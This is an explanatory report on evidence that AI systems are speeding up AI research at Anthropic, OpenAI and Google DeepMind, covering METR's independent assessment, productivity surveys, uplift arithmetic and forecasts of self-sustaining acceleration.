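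These results are compatible with a loop that is still too weak today. Cunningham and colleagues study how much current models add to research, while the simulations project what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over tasks and becoming more efficient at the recent rates. The simulated outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved fastest, and in none of the fifth where it improved most slowly.

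## What records from inside AI companies show

Estimates of r rely mostly on public data, such as published papers and staff numbers. AI companies have more direct records. They can measure how long their agents work and how often people step in, and test each new model before anyone outside the company sees it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published some of these records. Most of what they published describes activity, such as writing code, and only a little is evidence about whether AI is improving faster.

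### How much work the agents do

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but it is very unlikely that Anthropic would have paid someone to spend that long on it.

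OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure includes agents working at the same time and agents that other agents started. It measures running time, not output, so an agent that spends ten hours on a hopeless approach adds ten hours to the total.

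The agents mostly wrote code, though OpenAI's researchers also increasingly used them for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. That small share could understate their influence, since a decision about what to study can fit in one sentence, but OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were by then completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the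 software that runs trained models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

Faster coding has also created new bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code than people could review, so Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs. When Anthropic tested these checks on old code, they caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

### Choosing what to try next

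Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, working on code that Google's engineers had already optimised.

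That test gives the model an exact goal, but researchers also have to decide which experiments to run. Anthropic tested how well models make such decisions, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These moments favored the models, because the researchers had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

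In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with people more evenly. They created eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts. Each expert or model planned experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Both experts and models had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

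The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. In the simplest case, that means it needed about 17 hours to reach a result that took an expert 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

AI has become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the growth of the models' final scores has not accelerated. Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023.

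If the efficiency gains carry over to real research, they could ease the shortage of compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers with fixed hardware have to keep learning more from each experiment, and the TasteVal results suggest that AI might do this. But TasteVal's tasks give quick feedback and have answers that are easy to check, unlike experiments whose value becomes clear only in a very large model.

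Models are weaker at judging which projects deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, while guessing would give 50 percent and people agreed with one another on an estimated 77 percent. The test used only 92 pairs, so the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

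### How much faster people work

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams reported a median fourfold gain in productivity from working with Mythos Preview, compared with working without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

METR had said in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also knew from experience how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

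That experience included a controlled trial from early 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected to save time. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason not to rely on self-reported productivity.

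METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but developers who expected AI to help a lot became less willing to take part or to offer tasks they might have to do without it. METR therefore thought its new estimate was probably too low, and that the missing developers included some of the heaviest users of AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off.

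In another survey, in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed and value. An engineer who can now make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is twelve times as fast at making charts, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth an hour's work. An engineer who makes dozens of such charts could honestly report an enormous speedup without a comparable gain in value.

### Why faster researchers may not double the pace

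Even a correct figure for uplift would not show how fast AI is improving. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view on the forum LessWrong, considered what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code implies. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has also sped up the other work, or that people now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa concludes that the uplift is plausibly above two, but that research as a whole may have sped up by much less because it also needs compute.

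Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress to the uplift it would require. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to become nine times as productive, because the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour productivity.

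The table applies the same reasoning to different levels of uplift. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labour counts for only a third of research input.

| Uplift in labour | Overall pace if labour counts for half | Overall pace if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4-fold | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9-fold | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12-fold | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
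| 27-fold | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

This helps explain a dispute between Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic thought its staff's fourfold estimate was plausible, if somewhat high. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Both statements could be true by the arithmetic in the table.

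Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure itself. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would expect very powerful AI much sooner if the uplift were that high. He suggested surveying employees who understand exactly what different kinds of uplift mean, even if they were not representative of the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If labour counts for half, that would require an uplift of about 1.7 to 2.6.

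The table probably understates the uplift needed to sustain a faster pace, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months at double speed, the uplift needed might be about tenfold. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's depends on several rough assumptions, and the staff's is the kind of self-report that has misled people before.

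### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

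METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

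The estimate had risen as Anthropic added newer models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its description of Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before his article, and about 1.7 in its description of a newer Haiku model. He thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The public models alone might have fitted that pattern.

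METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the current speedup, but said this was substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, its help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

People still did the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This finding bears on the possibility of a fast take-off, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

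Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. It said this was to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR disclosed that it had wanted to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and other research, but that Anthropic had dropped this from the plan. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

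Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly responsible for the difference. Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report put the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

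Doubling the pace does not by itself show that research has passed the 15 percent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because passing it depends on how much each further improvement in the models adds to research.

### Other explanations for the speedup

The simplest challenge to METR's estimate is in its own report, where the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slow by comparison. If the lower figure is right and AI caused 80 percent of the speedup, AI raised the pace to only about 1.3 times the old rate, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

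Frontier AI progress had already sped up once without much help from coding agents. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. Anthropic did not release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the blogger nostalgebraist links the change to reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding them for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning. Most of the speedup came from OpenAI.

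Anthropic's scores on the public index began rising faster only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training a year later. Each company sped up once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, he would have expected the frontier as a whole to advance four times as fast as it did at first.

This is a serious objection to crediting AI with the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR's 80 percent describes the current speedup, which it thinks depends much more on AI. Its reasons for thinking so are among the evidence that Anthropic removed. But OpenAI's faster progress in 2024 lasted well beyond the initial change, so a new training method can apparently speed up progress for a long time without AI doing much of the research.

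Hiring may also have helped. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. He also redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when Mythos, a larger kind of model, appeared. On that graph, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if he allowed ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research. He suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and approached double only recently, but he admits the whole pattern could be noise.

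The newest public scores add little to this argument. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous best. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Two models above the trend could be the start of a faster one or could be chance.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If coding agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, companies with similar agents should also have sped up. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to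 more compute and investment.

A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI could have contributed a great deal to each new model while ideas got harder to find, leaving the pace unchanged, much as chip-design software helped transistor counts keep growing at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains that came after the October data. Without new measurements, his remark is weaker evidence than the company's own index.

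Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion. Since July, OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of agents about tenfold, and code per person had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. We would expect this if compute for experiments limited progress more than labour did. But agents could also improve research by choosing better experiments, which would not show up in that number.

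*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes another set of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI tested how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after the first stage of training. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

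AI's help is unlikely to explain the start of that change. A model released in February 2026 depends on research from 2025, and OpenAI says its typical researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the beginning of 2026. Larger training runs and training on more code that resembles the sample also reduce this kind of error. The figures suggest that something important changed in how OpenAI trains its models, but they don't show how much of the change came from AI.

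Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with the work agents do inside companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he calculates that the best models in September 2026 should have had an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. Using internal figures, his central estimate for OpenAI's agents at the same reliability is only about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes. The benchmark figure is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

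Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a large gap is not surprising, but the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Naam's comparison uses the frontier of all models, including ones that OpenAI and Google didn't have. When he used each company's own models, benchmark performance exceeded real performance by factors of 33 and 41. People also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, and some tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would keep the success rate low. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that faster progress on benchmarks means equally fast progress in research.

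### What insiders and forecasters expect

The companies expect to automate much more of their research soon. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall at today's level. In the path it considers most likely, AI does most of the work while people continue to choose research directions and judge the results.

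Companies benefit when investors believe such predictions. But leaders of both companies have also called for AI development to slow down, which makes their predictions harder to dismiss as advertising. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports a similar call from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Outside forecasters disagree widely. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Naam thinks data from real work point to much slower progress. An undated introduction to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D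 Acceleration*, a pilot study of what forecasters expect, was also more cautious, saying that AI agents might match people on challenging, months-long research projects in under a decade if trends continued.

Close observers have recently underestimated progress. If METR's central estimate is right, the speedup in 2026 was well above the range Greenblatt had expected. Mowshowitz says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These underestimates are a reason to take faster forecasts seriously, but they don't show that this year's highest forecast is correct.

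Some forecasts also depend heavily on very short trends. Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its probability that choosing experiments better would be enough to produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. The calculation assumes that the efficiency of the best models will keep doubling every three months, as it had since December 2025. After another year at that rate, the best model would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts. But the 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range of about 12 to 300 times.
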